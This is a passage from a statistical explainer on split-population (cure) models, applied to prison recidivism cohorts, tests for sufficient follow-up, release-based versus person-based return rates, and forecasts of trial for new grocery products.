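These error rates also apply to predictions of return by April 1984, since nobody could check whether a person would ever return. Some of the 532 may have gone back later, gone to prison in another state, or died.

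Schmidt and Witte concluded that the false positive rate was much too high to justify selective incapacitation. Targeting a smaller group lowered the rate only a little. Of the 31 people in the 1% with the highest predicted risk, 26 returned to prison, so a policy of holding this group would have held five people who, according to the records, did not return. Predicting success was easier because most people did not return. Only 13% of the 308 people with the lowest predicted risk returned, so the predictions might be useful for choosing candidates for early release.

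The enlarged models that Chung and colleagues developed lowered the false positive rate to 45–46% for the first cohort and left it at 47–48% for the second. They did better among the 15 people with the highest predicted risk, 14 of whom returned. Chung and colleagues still called a rate above 40% clearly unacceptable for such a policy. They doubted that more elaborate use of the same characteristics would help much, and thought substantial progress would require new and better data.

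There is also a more general objection to using the never-returning share this way. According to *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026), which concerns the same model in medicine, the model is best understood as describing the proportions in a population, not as classifying individuals. Nobody observes which group a censored person belongs to, so an individual label cannot be checked.

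### Later tests on recidivism data

Researchers have disagreed about whether six years of data are enough. Bierens and Carvalho left the never-returning share out of their model because their follow-up was only about 60 months. They thought that even Schmidt and Witte's 70 to 81 months caused difficulties, and that the model became feasible only with much longer follow-up, such as 21 years. De la Cruz, Fuentes and Padilla (2022), in *A Bayesian Mixture Cure Rate Model for Estimating Short-Term and Long-Term Recidivism*, replied that Schmidt and Witte had fitted their models without difficulty. They had, but the change in p from 0.45 to 0.71 supports Bierens and Carvalho's concern about the estimate.

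De la Cruz and colleagues used data with the longer follow-up, on 3,068 men convicted of sexual crimes against women in England and Wales in 1973, and counted any new conviction within 21 years as the event. A split model with Weibull timing fitted much better than an ordinary Weibull model, whether or not the models included personal characteristics. It was no better at reproducing the share of men reconvicted by a given date. After 21 years, 51.9% had been reconvicted. The split model's estimate was 0.7 points too high at 21 years and 1.7 points too high at three years. Logistic regression, a simpler method that predicts whether an event happens by a fixed date and ignores its timing, was off by 0.1 points at 21 years. The study checked each model against the same men used to fit it, so these results show how well the models describe past data, not how well they forecast.

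Men whose victim was under 16 were more likely to be reconvicted, but among the men who were reconvicted, the victim's age made no clear difference to the timing. The split model could show this difference between likelihood and timing, which logistic regression could not.

Short follow-up can also leave more than one plausible answer. *Bayesian inference and cure rate modeling for event history data* (2023) develops a more general model with a never-returning share and applies it to Iowa prison releases, all followed for three years. In almost all of the paper's simulated cases, where the true answers were known, the probability distributions for some estimates had more than one peak, meaning that clearly different sets of values fit the data reasonably well. In one case, two of four runs of a standard search algorithm got stuck at a minor peak. Finding the main peak reliably required an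 algorithm that runs many linked searches. An analyst who relies on a single search may therefore report one answer without noticing the others.

Barone and Farcomeni (2025), in *Latent class multi-state quantile regression with a cure fraction*, studied returns to jail in the United States between 2020 and 2023. Their model covers repeated detentions and allows for a share of people who never make a given transition. They found that 20% of people had a high cumulative hazard of return, and that this had little to do with age, gender, ethnicity or type of crime. One hidden group, about 10% of the population, accumulated up to two detentions per year of freedom. Age and criminal history were among the strongest predictors in North Carolina, but those data recorded returns to prison, not local jail.

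*Exploring Recidivism Through Bayesian Survival Models* (Ashraf, Parvej and Khan, December 2025) analyses 1,445 people who appear to come from the 1977–78 cohort and were followed for an average of 75 months. Ashraf and colleagues compared four timing distributions and, like Schmidt and Witte, found that the lognormal predicted best, but they did not allow for a share of people who never return. Their estimates imply that a person with average characteristics has a 38% chance of return within 75 months, which matches the actual share, and a 68% chance within 25 years. The 25-year figure is far above the 45% that Schmidt and Witte's split lognormal gives as the limit however long the follow-up.

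## Recidivism studies with long follow-up

Schmidt and Witte stopped counting returns to prison after 81 months, too early to show whether the share who returned would level off near 45%, as their model implied, or keep rising. A few research teams have followed offenders for nine years or more. In the largest of these studies, the cumulative recidivism rate was still rising slowly when follow-up ended.

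### Nine and ten years of federal data

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) drew a random sample of 67,966 of the 401,288 people released from state prisons in 30 states in 2005. It first collected five years of their criminal records and later added four more. *2018 Update on Prisoner Recidivism* (Alper, Durose and Markman, 2018) counts any new arrest as the event. The records include arrests outside the state of release, and BJS left out people who died during follow-up, so moving away and dying distort these figures much less than they did the North Carolina ones.

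| Year after release | Cumulative share with a new arrest | Hazard rate in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.9% | 44% |
| 2 | 60.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 68.4% | 21% |
| 4 | 73.5% | 16% |
| 5 | 77.0% | 13% |
| 6 | 79.4% | 10% |
| 7 | 81.1% | 8% |
| 8 | 82.4% | 7% |
| 9 | 83.4% | 6% |

In year 9 only one person in 100 had a first arrest, so the curve looks almost flat. But few people remained without an arrest by then, and their risk was still about 6% a year. An analyst who assumed that the 31.6% without an arrest at year 3 had given up crime would have been wrong about 47% of them, who were arrested in years 4 to 9.

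The figures also allow a holdout test. A split-population model with a constant hazard, fitted to the first three years, gives an estimate of 0.74 for p, which the observed curve passed early in year 5. Fitted to five years, the model gives 0.79, which the curve passed in year 6. Fitted to all nine years, it gives 0.84, which leaves less than half a percentage point for all future recidivism, although the curve rose by a full point in year 9 alone. The estimate rises with longer follow-up, as it did for the Illinois parolees.

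The exponential-gamma model does much better. Fitted to the data at years 1 and 3 (r = 0.82, α = 0.98 years), it predicts that 77.4% will have been arrested by year 5 and 85.1% by year 9, against actual figures of 77.0% and 83.4%. It overpredicts slightly because the real hazard fell a little faster than the model allows. A small share of people who are never arrested again would explain that, and so would people becoming less likely to offend as they age. Age clearly matters in this cohort, where 90% of those aged 24 or younger at release were arrested within nine years, compared with 43% of those aged 60 or older.

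The Bureau of Justice Statistics later followed people released from prison in 24 states in 2008 for ten years. About 66% were arrested within three years and 82% within ten. About 61% returned to prison within ten years, for a new sentence or for violating parole or probation. This return rate is well above the 45% that Schmidt and Witte estimated would eventually return, though their data came from one state in an earlier decade and from a search of only that state's records. Researchers also dispute how well one year's releases represent everyone who has been to prison, since people who go in and out often are more likely to be released in any given year.

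Long follow-up is rarer for particular kinds of crime. According to *Sex Offender Recidivism*, a review of more than 70 years of research, most studies have an average follow-up of about eight years, and the few longer ones generally have very small samples. Pooling different studies is a poor substitute for following one cohort. In *Examining Benchmarks of Sexual Recidivism Rates*, a meta-analysis of American and Canadian work, the average rate in the Canadian studies rises from 6% with follow-up under three years to 24% with twelve years or more. In the American studies it rises from 6% to 14% at eight to twelve years, then drops to 12% at twelve years or more. The cumulative share who reoffend cannot fall in a single cohort, so the drop must come from differences between the American studies, only five of which are in the longest follow-up group.

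### Essex County: sudden stopping or gradual decline

Criminologists define "desistance", or giving up crime, in two ways. Under one definition, an offender's rate of offending drops to zero at a single moment, and under the other it declines over years to zero or near it. In *Long-Term Crime Desistance and Recidivism Patterns*, Kurlychek, Bushway and Brame (2012) tested both definitions against 18 years of data on a cohort of people with felony convictions in Essex County, New Jersey.

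Kurlychek and colleagues distinguished the two definitions by the hazard each implies for the cohort. If some people have already stopped and the rest reoffend at a steady rate, the cohort's hazard falls only because active offenders leave the group as they reoffend, and it ends up close to zero. If each person's own risk declines slowly, the cohort's hazard can stay above zero for longer. The two patterns look alike early in a study. Kurlychek and colleagues fitted several timing distributions, each with its own assumption about how risk changes, and compared how well they described the data.

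Kurlychek and colleagues concluded that some people had already stopped offending when follow-up began. The model that fitted best overall had three parameters and a risk that peaks and then declines for a long time. This suggests that the people who were still active became less likely to reoffend over the years. But a simpler model with two groups fitted almost as well overall and better in the later years. Kurlychek and colleagues took this as a sign that the slow decline in the cohort's hazard came from its changing composition and that individual risks need not have declined at all.

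The later years deserve extra weight here because the models differ most there about who will never fail. But the gradual model fit the data as a whole better, so the result does not clearly favor sudden stopping. The two-group model also does not show that the successful people had stopped by the first day, because Maltz's "critical time" model, in which people stop at random moments after release, produces the same curve of first failures.

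Rocque (2021), in *But What Does It Mean?*, a review for the US National Institute of Justice, objects to yes-or-no measures of desistance, which he defines as a process in which a person's risk of antisocial conduct declines. He recommends measuring it with several indicators over as long a period as possible, and warns that follow-up of less than nine or ten years may miss part of the process. He also cites a caution in a 1986 report to the US National Academy of Sciences that a gap in offending could be random and amount to "false desistance".

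The objection is a strong one against any model of first events. A man who goes from twenty offences a year to one in a decade has changed a great deal, but if that one offence leads to an arrest, a split-population model counts him as a failure. Such models also leave out every arrest after the first. In the federal data, 24% of the 2005 cohort were arrested in year 9, but only 4% of those people were being arrested for the first time since release. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck met the same difficulty in one of the earliest long studies, which followed a group of young men for 15 years after release. About 80% of the men reoffended within five years, and in the next round of follow-up the Gluecks began sorting them into successes, partial failures and total failures.

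### Philadelphia: three definitions, three shares

Estimates of the share of offenders who stop can differ by more than 20 percentage points depending on how stopping is defined. Brame, Bushway and Paternoster (2003), in *Examining the Prevalence of Criminal Desistance*, used the criminal records of the 13,160 men in the Philadelphia Birth Cohort Study, all born in 1958. They estimated what share of those who had offended before age 18 had stopped by age 27.

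| Definition of having stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| Strict: no offence during follow-up | 61.2% |
| Approximate: offending falls to a low level | 47.2% |
| Split-population: a never-occurring share, estimated by the model | 36.6–38.3% |

The approximate definition gives a smaller share than the strict one, even though it sounds looser. This is probably because the strict figure is a count of clean records, while the approximate figure is an estimate based on underlying rates of offending. A man who offends once in ten years on average is still active, but he has a 41% chance of a clean record over nine years.

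The split-population estimate goes further in the same direction. If only about 37% will never offend again, p is about 0.63, and roughly four in ten of the men with clean records at 27 will offend again. Brame and colleagues argued that this model offers a way to identify true desisters, and that the differences among the three results show how much a model's assumptions matter.

The strict share can only fall as follow-up lengthens, just as the share of the 2005 federal cohort without an arrest fell from 32% at year 3 to 17% at year 9. So 61.2% overestimates the share of men who had stopped for good, leaving aside those whose offences never reached the records. The size of the overestimate depends on the fitted timing distribution, and the narrow range of 36.6% to 38.3% does not include the uncertainty about that choice. Checking the choice would require records from the men's thirties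 and forties.

### When is follow-up sufficient?

*Aboriginal and Nonaboriginal Recidivism in Western Australia* (Broadhurst, Maller and colleagues, 1988) studied all prisoners first released from a Western Australian prison between July 1975 and June 1984, using the models of Stollmack and Harris and of Maltz and McCleary. According to an Australian Institute of Criminology report on arrests (2020), a split-population model with Weibull timing fitted the state's prison data well. Ross Maller later worked with Zhou on the general problem of deciding whether follow-up was long enough, and in the early 1990s they published a formal test.

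A person who will never have the event is called immune, and everyone else is called susceptible. In a cohort like the Western Australian one, follow-up varies from person to person. People released in 1975 could be followed for nine years longer than those released in 1984, so the end of the curve depends on the few who were released first.

Maller and Zhou's test compares L, the time of the last recorded event, with M, the longest time anyone was under observation. If events were still occurring when follow-up ended, L will be close to M in a large sample. A long gap between them suggests that no susceptible people were left under observation.

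To judge whether the gap is long, the analyst counts the events in a window of the same length ending at L. An empty gap is unlikely to be due to chance if that window contains many events, but it means little if the window contains only two or three.

Maller, Resnick and Shemehsavar (2021) showed in *Exact and Asymptotic Tests for Sufficient Followup in Censored Survival Data* that when follow-up is too short, the chance of finding N or more events in the window is about (3/4)^N in large samples. The 3/4 comes from the way observation ends. If people's follow-up times are spread evenly, the number still under observation shrinks steadily to zero at M, so a stretch reaching back twice as far from M contains four times as many events on average. Each late event therefore has a three-in-four chance of falling in the window rather than the gap. For ten events, the chance that all of them fall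 in the window is 5.6%, and Maller and colleagues put the cut-off for a 5% test at 9.41 events.

*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* applies the test for sufficient follow-up to 261 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, for whom the event was death, relapse or failure of the first treatment. The last event came at 4.60 years and the longest follow-up was 7.28 years, a gap of 2.68 years. The window of the same length ending at the last event, from 1.92 to 4.60 years, contains 19 events. Since (3/4)^19 is about 0.4%, follow-up is sufficient by this test. The curve levels off with 32.7% of patients free of the event.

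A plateau can also fail the test. Maller and colleagues examined records of 4,248 patients with one type of glioma, a brain cancer, whose survival curve levels off with 32% still alive. The last death came at 435 months and the longest follow-up was 503 months, so the curve is flat for 68 months. But only three other deaths occurred in the 68 months before the last one, so the test gives (3/4)^3, or 42%. With so few people left under observation, more than five years without a death could easily be chance. For 54,375 patients with other types of glioma, the flat stretch was short, but the equally long window before the last death contained 13 deaths, which was enough to pass.

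The recidivism cohorts fall well short of this standard. About 680 people in the BJS sample had a first arrest in year 9, nearly two a day, so the last one must have come within days of the end of follow-up. The Illinois parolees were also still failing in the final month.

### How reliable the test is

Because the test depends on the last event, one late failure can overturn its result. If a single leukaemia patient had relapsed at 7.2 years, the gap would have shrunk to about a month, the window would have been empty, and the conclusion would have reversed. In 2007 Klebanov and Yakovlev called this a defect, since longer follow-up can weaken the evidence that follow-up was sufficient. Maller and colleagues replied that a late failure is real evidence that events had not ended, and that a test should reflect it, though they accept that the statistic is very sensitive to one or a few late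 failures. The reply is fair, but it also means that a pass is provisional.

A more serious problem is that the test too often finds follow-up sufficient when it isn't. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, simulated exponential waiting times, for which follow-up is never strictly sufficient. A test at the 5% level should have found it sufficient in no more than about 5% of samples, but the rate was far higher. Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom (2023), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes*, found that the excess grows as follow-up gets longer.

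Some of these errors are harmless. With 500 people, an eventual share of 0.6 and follow-up long enough to catch 99% of the events, only about three events are still to come, and missing them hardly changes the estimate of p. Yuen and Musta therefore ask the more practical question of whether the chance that an eventual event comes after follow-up ends is below some small figure, such as 1%. Their test uses the rate at which new events are still arriving at the end. It controlled errors better than the older test in most of their simulations, but every method did very badly when p was small and censoring was heavy. The test also requires the analyst to specify, from outside the data, a time after which events are practically impossible.

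Xie and colleagues turned the test around, so that follow-up counts as sufficient unless the data show otherwise. They compare the height of the curve at the end with an extrapolated height. Take the last part of the follow-up and cut it into two equal halves. If the curve rises by a in the first half and by b in the second, the extrapolated estimate of p is

F(start) + a² / (a − b),

which is where the curve would end if each later stretch of the same length brought a rise smaller by the same ratio, b/a. For the federal cohort, years 1, 3 and 5 give an estimate of 0.82, better than the 0.79 from the constant-hazard model, but the real curve passed it in year 8. Years 5, 7 and 9 give 0.86.

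In a small sample, passing the reversed test is weak evidence that follow-up was sufficient. In one simulated setting, where 30% of people were immune and follow-up was too short, the test detected this in 13% of samples of 400 people and 94% of samples of 1,800. Yuen and Musta consider the original direction safer when there is real doubt, because wrongly assuming sufficient follow-up does more damage than wrongly rejecting it.

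A cohort's plateau may hide a group whose members are still reoffending, for example when the cohort includes both older and younger prisoners. In *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates*, Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom (2025) point out that requiring every group to pass the test separately is too strict, because small groups seldom provide enough evidence. They developed a less strict version.

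The way data are collected also matters. The tutorial describes a transplant study of 48 patients with one year of active monitoring and a longest follow-up of 1.6 years. The full data gave little support for a share of patients who would never have the event. When the analysts cut the data off at one year, the conclusion reversed, possibly because events go unreported or are reported late once active monitoring ends. Recidivism studies based on criminal records rely on passive follow-up throughout.

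None of these tests gives the number of extra years an analyst should wait. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-up Time*, calculate it from the fitted model. With Weibull timing, the time by which only a proportion δ of the eventual events are still to come is

t = b · (−ln δ)^(1/k),

where k is the shape and b the scale of the distribution. For the leukaemia patients, k is 0.80 and b is 0.75 years, so 99% of the events should have come by about year 5, and the trial ran past year 7.

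The calculation is reliable only if the fitted curve is correct, and Silva-Resende and colleagues state that their test assumes a correctly specified model. A split-population model with Weibull timing fits the first three years of the federal cohort almost perfectly, with p at 0.80, k at 0.80 and b at 1.3 years. With these values, the formula implies that 99% of all first arrests should occur within about nine years. At nine years the actual share arrested was 83.4%, already above the fitted limit of 80%, and it was still rising by about one percentage point a year.

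## Return to prison counted by release and by person

Most of the estimates so far come from release cohorts, meaning everyone who left prison in a given year. Counted that way, about half of American state prisoners go back within three to five years. But Rhodes, Gaes and colleagues (2014), in *Following Incarceration, Most Released Offenders Never Return to Prison*, found that about two in three people who enter and leave prison never return. Both figures come from state prison records, but they differ partly because the second is a share of people rather than releases, and partly because of the weights Rhodes and colleagues used.

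The first figure has also fallen. According to the Council on Criminal Justice, the three-year return rate dropped from about 50% for people released in 2005 to 39% for those released in 2012. The National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022) reports a five-year rate of 46% for the 2012 group.

### Why repeaters fill a release cohort

Suppose that 300 people enter prison for the first time every year and that every term lasts one year. Two hundred of them never come back, and the other 100 return three years after each release until they have served five terms. William Rhodes used a similar example in *Measuring Post Prison Outcomes*, a set of slides for the National Academies.

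After about 20 years the numbers become steady. Each year 700 people leave prison: 200 who are imprisoned only once, and 100 repeaters at each of their five releases. The repeaters at their first four releases will return, which is 400 of the 700, or 57%. But of every 300 people who enter prison for the first time, only 100 ever return, or 33%. The percentages differ because repeaters are a third of the people but five-sevenths of the releases.

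Someone who leaves prison k times has k chances to appear in a given year's release cohort. If a share s of people leave k times, and the average person leaves m times, the people who leave k times make up k · s / m of the cohort. Everyone returns one time fewer than they leave, so the share of releases that lead to a return is 1 − 1/m.

Georgia's prison records go back far enough to test this. *Event- and Offender-Based Recidivism Methodology Using the National Corrections Reporting Program* (Rhodes, Gaes and colleagues, 2019) counted the returns of all 49,888 people born between 1965 and 1970 who had left a Georgia prison at least once, then identified which of them appeared in the release cohorts of 2000 to 2005. The expected shares in the table come from the formula, with m = 2.02.

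| Returns to prison | Share of people | Expected share of a release cohort | Actual share of a release cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.1% | 26.8% | 26.1% |
| 1 | 20.4% | 20.2% | 20.4% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 6.2% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| 5 or more | 4.4% | 14.9% | 14.8% |

The formula is almost exactly right. More than half of the people who have been in a Georgia prison never return, but they make up only about a quarter of those who leave in a typical year.

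In the Georgia group, 46% of people returned at least once, and 51% of releases led to a return. The gap is small because the chance of returning rose only from 46% after a first release to 56% after a second and 58% after a third. If everyone had the same chance of returning after every release, the two rates would be equal, however many people were released more than once.

### The 17-state study

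Rhodes and colleagues used the National Corrections Reporting Program, through which state prison departments send the federal government a record of each admission and release. For the 2014 study they had records covering 2000 to 2012 from 17 states and shorter periods from others. Each person has an identifier in the records, so an analyst can link that person's prison terms within a state.

The method borrows from survey research. Rhodes compares a release cohort to a sample of shoppers interviewed in a mall. The interviewer meets regular visitors far more often than occasional ones, so each regular must be given less weight for the sample to represent everyone who uses the mall.

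The 2019 report sets out the weights for a 15-year window, 2000 to 2014. Someone who left prison once in those years has a 1 in 15 chance of having left in 2000, and someone who left three times has a 3 in 15 chance. So the analyst takes everyone released in 2000, gives a weight of 1 to those who left prison once in the window and 1/3 to those who left three times, and calculates the share of the total weight that belongs to people who returned.

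For the 17 states, the National Academies compare the results with and without the weights. Each state counts equally, whatever its size.

| | Release cohort, no weights | Weighted to represent people |
|---|---|---|
| Returned within 1 year | 21% | 12% |
| Returned within 3 years | 39% | 23% |
| Returned within 5 years | 46% | 27% |
| Did not return during the records | 51% | 68% |

In the weighted data, 20% of people returned to prison once and 11% more than once. The 2019 report used two more years of records, from 16 states, and found that 57% of the 2000 release cohort had returned, compared with 35% after weighting.

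Rhodes thought that most of the single returns were for technical violations, which means breaking a condition of parole, such as the requirement to report to an officer. However, the National Academies cite a study of more than 265,000 parole violations in California in 2003–04, 65% of which involved conduct that would have broken the state's criminal law.

### Whether the weights give the right share

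The weights assume that a person's releases fall at random across the 15 years, as they would if everyone stayed at risk of prison throughout, but people start and stop offending.

In the invented prison, 700 people leave in the first year of a 15-year window. Of these, 300 have no later release in the window and get a weight of 1. The other 400 have two, three or four releases, and their weights add up to 133. The weighted return rate is 133/433, or 31%, slightly below the true 33%. It is low because 100 of the 300 are repeaters leaving for the last time. Their earlier terms came before the window, so they get the same weight as people who have been to prison only once.

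The error is much larger for careers like those in Georgia, where many people served two or three terms. About half of the people in a release cohort do not return after that release, but nearly half of those had served earlier terms. If the window is long enough to catch every later return, the weighted return rate is about 28%, although 46% of the people returned.

Rhodes and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They acknowledged that releases probably bunch early in a career, which would make an estimate from the 2000 cohort too low, but they judged the bias small or nonexistent, citing tests they left out of the report.

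A finite window also causes an error in the opposite direction. If one type of offender goes to prison at a rate λ₁ a year and another at a lower rate λ₂, a window of W years over-represents the first type by a factor of

(1 − e^(−λ₁W)) / (1 − e^(−λ₂W)).

If one type of person goes to prison every two years on average and another every 20 years, a one-year window over-represents the first type by a factor of 8. A 15-year window still over-represents it by a factor of 1.9, because nearly half of the second type never appear in it. This makes the estimated return rate too high, so the method needs long records.

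Counts of whole careers need no weights. In Illinois, 53% of the 53,940 people in the group born from 1972 to 1977 returned to prison at least once, compared with 46% in Georgia. Among the 16 states in the 2019 report, the middle half had weighted return rates between 32% and 39%. The career counts omit people who first go to prison late in life, and older people return less often, so they may somewhat overstate the return rate for the whole population. Even so, they put the share who never return at about half in these two states, well below two in three.

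### What "never" covers

"Never returned" in the 17-state study means that no return appeared in one state's records by the end of 2012. Rhodes argued that two in three was probably close to the lifetime figure because the weighted curve was so flat in its last years. With records to 2014, the share who had never returned fell from 68% to 65%, though the set of states also changed slightly. A curve that looks flat is weak evidence of the lifetime figure, as the federal arrest figures for the 2005 cohort showed.

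The records can miss returns to prison in another state. According to the 2019 report, this is a minor problem, since only 10.9% of new arrests within five years of release take place in another state and only 28.2% of arrests lead to prison. A larger gap is that the records generally leave out local jails. In Massachusetts, for example, people with a minimum sentence under two and a half years serve it in a county jail, so someone there could be locked up again several times and still count as never having returned to prison. Return rates can instead look high in a state that readily sends people back to prison for technical violations, because the 2019 report counts any return of more than 30 days, whatever the reason.

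Rhodes and colleagues advise caution about estimates for the youngest people. Someone who turned 18 in 2010 had at most a few years to leave prison and return.

### Which figure answers which question

Rhodes and colleagues recommend counting people to find out how many cycle in and out of prison, but not for every question. A prison department forecasting how many beds it will need has to count releases, because it must house the same person at each return. In the invented prison, it should plan for 400 returns from each year's 700 releases. Releases are also the right unit for evaluating a training programme inside prison, deciding how much supervision a year's releases will need, and studying parole revocations.

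They also recommend counting people to judge how well a prison system performs over time, but that use is more doubtful. Suppose courts in the invented example start giving probation to 100 of the 200 people who would have served a single term. The return rate by release rises from 57% to 67%, and the rate by person from 33% to 50%, although nobody behaves differently after prison. Das and Butts (2026), in *Recidivism*, warn of a similar distortion when officials compare programmes, because those that take high-risk people look less effective.

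The National Academies accept the distinction between the two counts and give examples of people confusing them. A federal health office used return rates for one year's prison releases to describe everyone leaving prison or jail, and a student magazine used them to describe all former prisoners. The National Academies also state that the two counts may agree when a prison population is stationary, with constant and equal admissions and releases. That condition is not enough, because the invented prison meets it and its two rates are 57% and 33%. The rates agree only if people who return often are no more likely than others to return after any given release.

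A split-population model fitted to a release cohort also counts by release, so its never-occurring share, 1 − p, estimates the share of that year's releases that are never followed by a return to prison. In Georgia, with complete follow-up, that share would be 49%, but nearly half of it would be repeaters leaving prison for the last time. People who go to prison once and stay out make up only about 26% of the cohort, so the 49% does not measure their share. Schmidt and Witte's estimate that 55% of those released in North Carolina would never return has the same limitation.

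Kalra, Vegetabile and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, addressed this issue in *How Different Sampling Methods Paint Vastly Different Pictures of Recidivism* (2022), focusing on debates about the lasting penalties of a conviction, such as difficulty finding work. These debates concern everyone with a criminal record, but the most-cited recidivism rates come from cohorts that overrepresent frequent offenders. Many people with a conviction never go to prison, and they reoffend less. RAND's *Having Trouble Finding Good Workers?* reports that 80% of people with a criminal record in one group of five states did not reoffend within a decade, compared with 66% in two states with higher rates.

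Official statistics still mostly count releases. According to the CSG Justice Center's *50 States, 1 Goal* (2026), 33 states define recidivism as a return to state prison within three years by members of a yearly release cohort. South Dakota's rate on this kind of measure reached 50% in its 2025 report, and KOTA Radio correctly described it as half of the people released. Prison Legal News' *Half of South Dakota's Prison Population Returns to Prison* applied the same figure to everyone in the state's prisons, including people who may not leave for decades.

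## Households that never try a new grocery product

Market researchers use the split-population model to forecast how many households will try a new grocery product. The event is a household's first purchase, which the industry calls a trial. Each household can have only one trial, so the distinction between counting releases and counting people in reoffending studies doesn't arise. The follow-up usually lasts a year, long enough for holdout tests.

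### Test markets and the first ceiling

Before launching a new drink or margarine nationally, a company may sell it in a few small cities for up to a year. Information Resources, an American research firm, ran such tests through a service called BehaviorScan. Participating shops stocked the product immediately, and the firm recorded the purchases of a panel of households. Fader and Hardie describe one test, of a juice drink they call Kiwi Bubbles to hide its real name. By week 24, 101 of the 1,499 households in the panel had tried it, and 35 of those had bought it again. Only households that have tried a product can buy it again, so a sales forecast starts with the number of triers.

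Fourt and Woodlock published an early method for this forecast in 1960, when about four in five new grocery products failed. In panel records they saw that the number of first-time buyers shrank from one period to the next, and that the cumulative share seemed to approach a limit well below 100% of households. Their formula for the share of households that buy for the first time in period i was, in the notation used here,

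p · (1 − q) · q^(i−1),

where q is the chance that a household that will eventually buy gets through a period without doing so. This is the monthly parole model, 17 years before Maltz and McCleary.

It is natural to assume a ceiling on the share of households that will ever try a new grocery product, since a household without a cat has little reason to try a new cat food. Even successful products reach only a minority of homes. Among 19 BehaviorScan products, the share of households that had tried the product within a year ranged from 7% to 38%.

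But the formula flattened too early. People who buy a lot in a product category tend to find a new brand sooner than people who buy little, so first purchases kept trickling in after the formula had nearly levelled off. To correct for this, Fourt and Woodlock added a small constant to every period's count in their model, the earliest grocery model with never-buyers. The constant, later known as a stretch term, improves the fit but would in time push the share of households that have bought above 100%.

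### Eight models and nineteen products

By the 1990s there were many models but little evidence about which forecast best. Hardie, Fader and Wisniewski (1998), in *An empirical comparison of new product trial forecasting models*, fitted eight of them to the first 13 weeks of data on the 19 BehaviorScan products, then to the first 26, and each time forecast the rest of the year.

In Hardie and colleagues' comparison, the four simplest models forecast best. All four start from a constant hazard for each household and add a never-buying share, rates that vary across households, or both; one also has a stretch term. The four models that did worse had more flexible curves. They included a Weibull model with never-buyers and the Bass model, in which earlier buyers influence later ones and sales can follow an S-shape. A flexible curve can fit chance variation in the first few weeks and carry it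 into the forecast. Models in which households buy at different rates also tended to forecast better than models with a single rate.

Wright and Stern (2015), in *Forecasting New Product Trial with Analogous Series*, repeated the test on 12 national launches in New Zealand, the United States and Britain. Eight were foods and four were drugs, where trial meant a doctor's first prescription. They used three of the four simple models, omitting the one with the stretch term because it can predict more triers than there are households. The table shows the average error in the forecast for week 52, as a percentage of the actual number.

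| Model | Test markets, 13 weeks of data | Test markets, 26 weeks | National launches, 13 weeks | National launches, 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying rates, no never-buyers (exponential-gamma) | 23% | 12% | 28% | 9% |
| Varying rates and never-buyers | 24% | 12% | 28% | 9% |
| One rate and never-buyers | 24% | 18% | 31% | 10% |

When a model lets rates vary across households, adding a never-buying share makes no useful difference in any column. When a model has only one rate, adding the share gives most of the improvement that varying rates would, but in the test markets the error at 26 weeks is still clearly larger than with varying rates. Most of the other differences are about a point, which means little with 12 or 19 products.

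### Three components, present or absent

Published models differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of one component. Fader, Hardie and Zeithammer (2003), in *Forecasting New Product Trial in a Controlled Test Market Environment*, built eight models by including or omitting each of three components: a share of households that never buy, buying rates that vary between households by a gamma distribution, and the effects of promotions. They fitted all eight to five products, using 8 to 51 weeks of data, and measured the error over the remaining weeks.

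Letting the buying rate vary across households mattered most. Once a model did this, adding a never-buying share barely improved its accuracy, and the estimates of that share were unstable. Including the share did help when the model gave all households the same rate or when the fitting period was very long.

The first situation is easy to see in the data that Hardie and colleagues published, which give weekly counts for all 19 products, labeled A to S. By week 46, 185 of the 1,300 households in the panel for product A had tried it. A model with a single rate and no never-buyers, set to match that count, predicts 55 buyers by week 13, but the actual number was 139. The predicted curve is nearly a straight line, whereas the real one rises steeply and then bends. Either a never-buying share or varying rates can produce the bend, but a model with neither cannot.

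For Product B, whose counts are those of Kiwi Bubbles, a model in which purchase rates vary across households forecasts better than one with never-buyers and a single rate for everyone else. Fitted to the first 24 weeks, the never-buyer model forecasts 123 buyers by week 52 and at most 127 ever. An exponential-gamma model, which lets rates vary, forecasts 142 by week 52 when matched to the counts at weeks 4 and 24. The actual number was 139.

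The predictions of the two components differ mainly in the tail of the curve, so only a long fitting period provides much information about the share of households that never buy. By the end of such a period, few weeks of the year are left to forecast.

### The false plateau of product A

The number of households that had tried product A rose only from 179 in week 30 to 185 in week 46. To a marketing manager, it would have looked as if the product had found all its buyers. The table gives estimates from a model with one rate and a share of households that never buy, fitted by maximum likelihood at different points in the year.

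| Weeks of data used | Buyers so far | Estimate of eventual buyers | Week in which the count passed the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 139 | 169 | 28 |
| 26 | 166 | 172 | 30 |
| 30 | 179 | 188 | 47 |
| 46 | 185 | 187 | 47 |
| 52 | 205 | 211 | records end |

At week 46, the estimate of p, the share of households that will ever buy, is 14.4%, or 187 households. The model estimates that 1,113 of the 1,115 households that had not yet bought never will, and it predicts less than one new buyer in the last six weeks. But 16 households bought product A for the first time in week 47, and the total number of buyers reached 205 by week 52.

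The estimate had also been steady, at 188 in week 30 and 187 in week 46. The second estimate was hardly independent of the first, because both relied on the same period of few first purchases, but an analyst could reasonably have taken the agreement as confirmation. The only warning in the data was that the curve had never gone completely flat. One household made its first purchase in week 45 and a different household made its first in week 46, so the data would have failed Maller and Zhou's test for sufficient follow-up.

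Several weeks without a new buyer don't show that a product has reached its ceiling. By week 11, 22 of 658 households had tried Product O, ten of them in the last seven weeks, but no other household tried it until week 19. The same model, fitted at week 18, gives a ceiling of 23 households, yet 53 had tried the product by the end of the year. In the last four weeks of the year, 15 of the 19 products were still gaining first-time buyers.

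Hardie and colleagues' file does not include a reason for the jump in week 47. The most likely cause is a coupon, a price cut or a special display, since it is hard to see why else 16 households would try a year-old product in the same week. If so, some of the households that looked like never-buyers were waiting for a better offer.

### Why the two components compete for the same data

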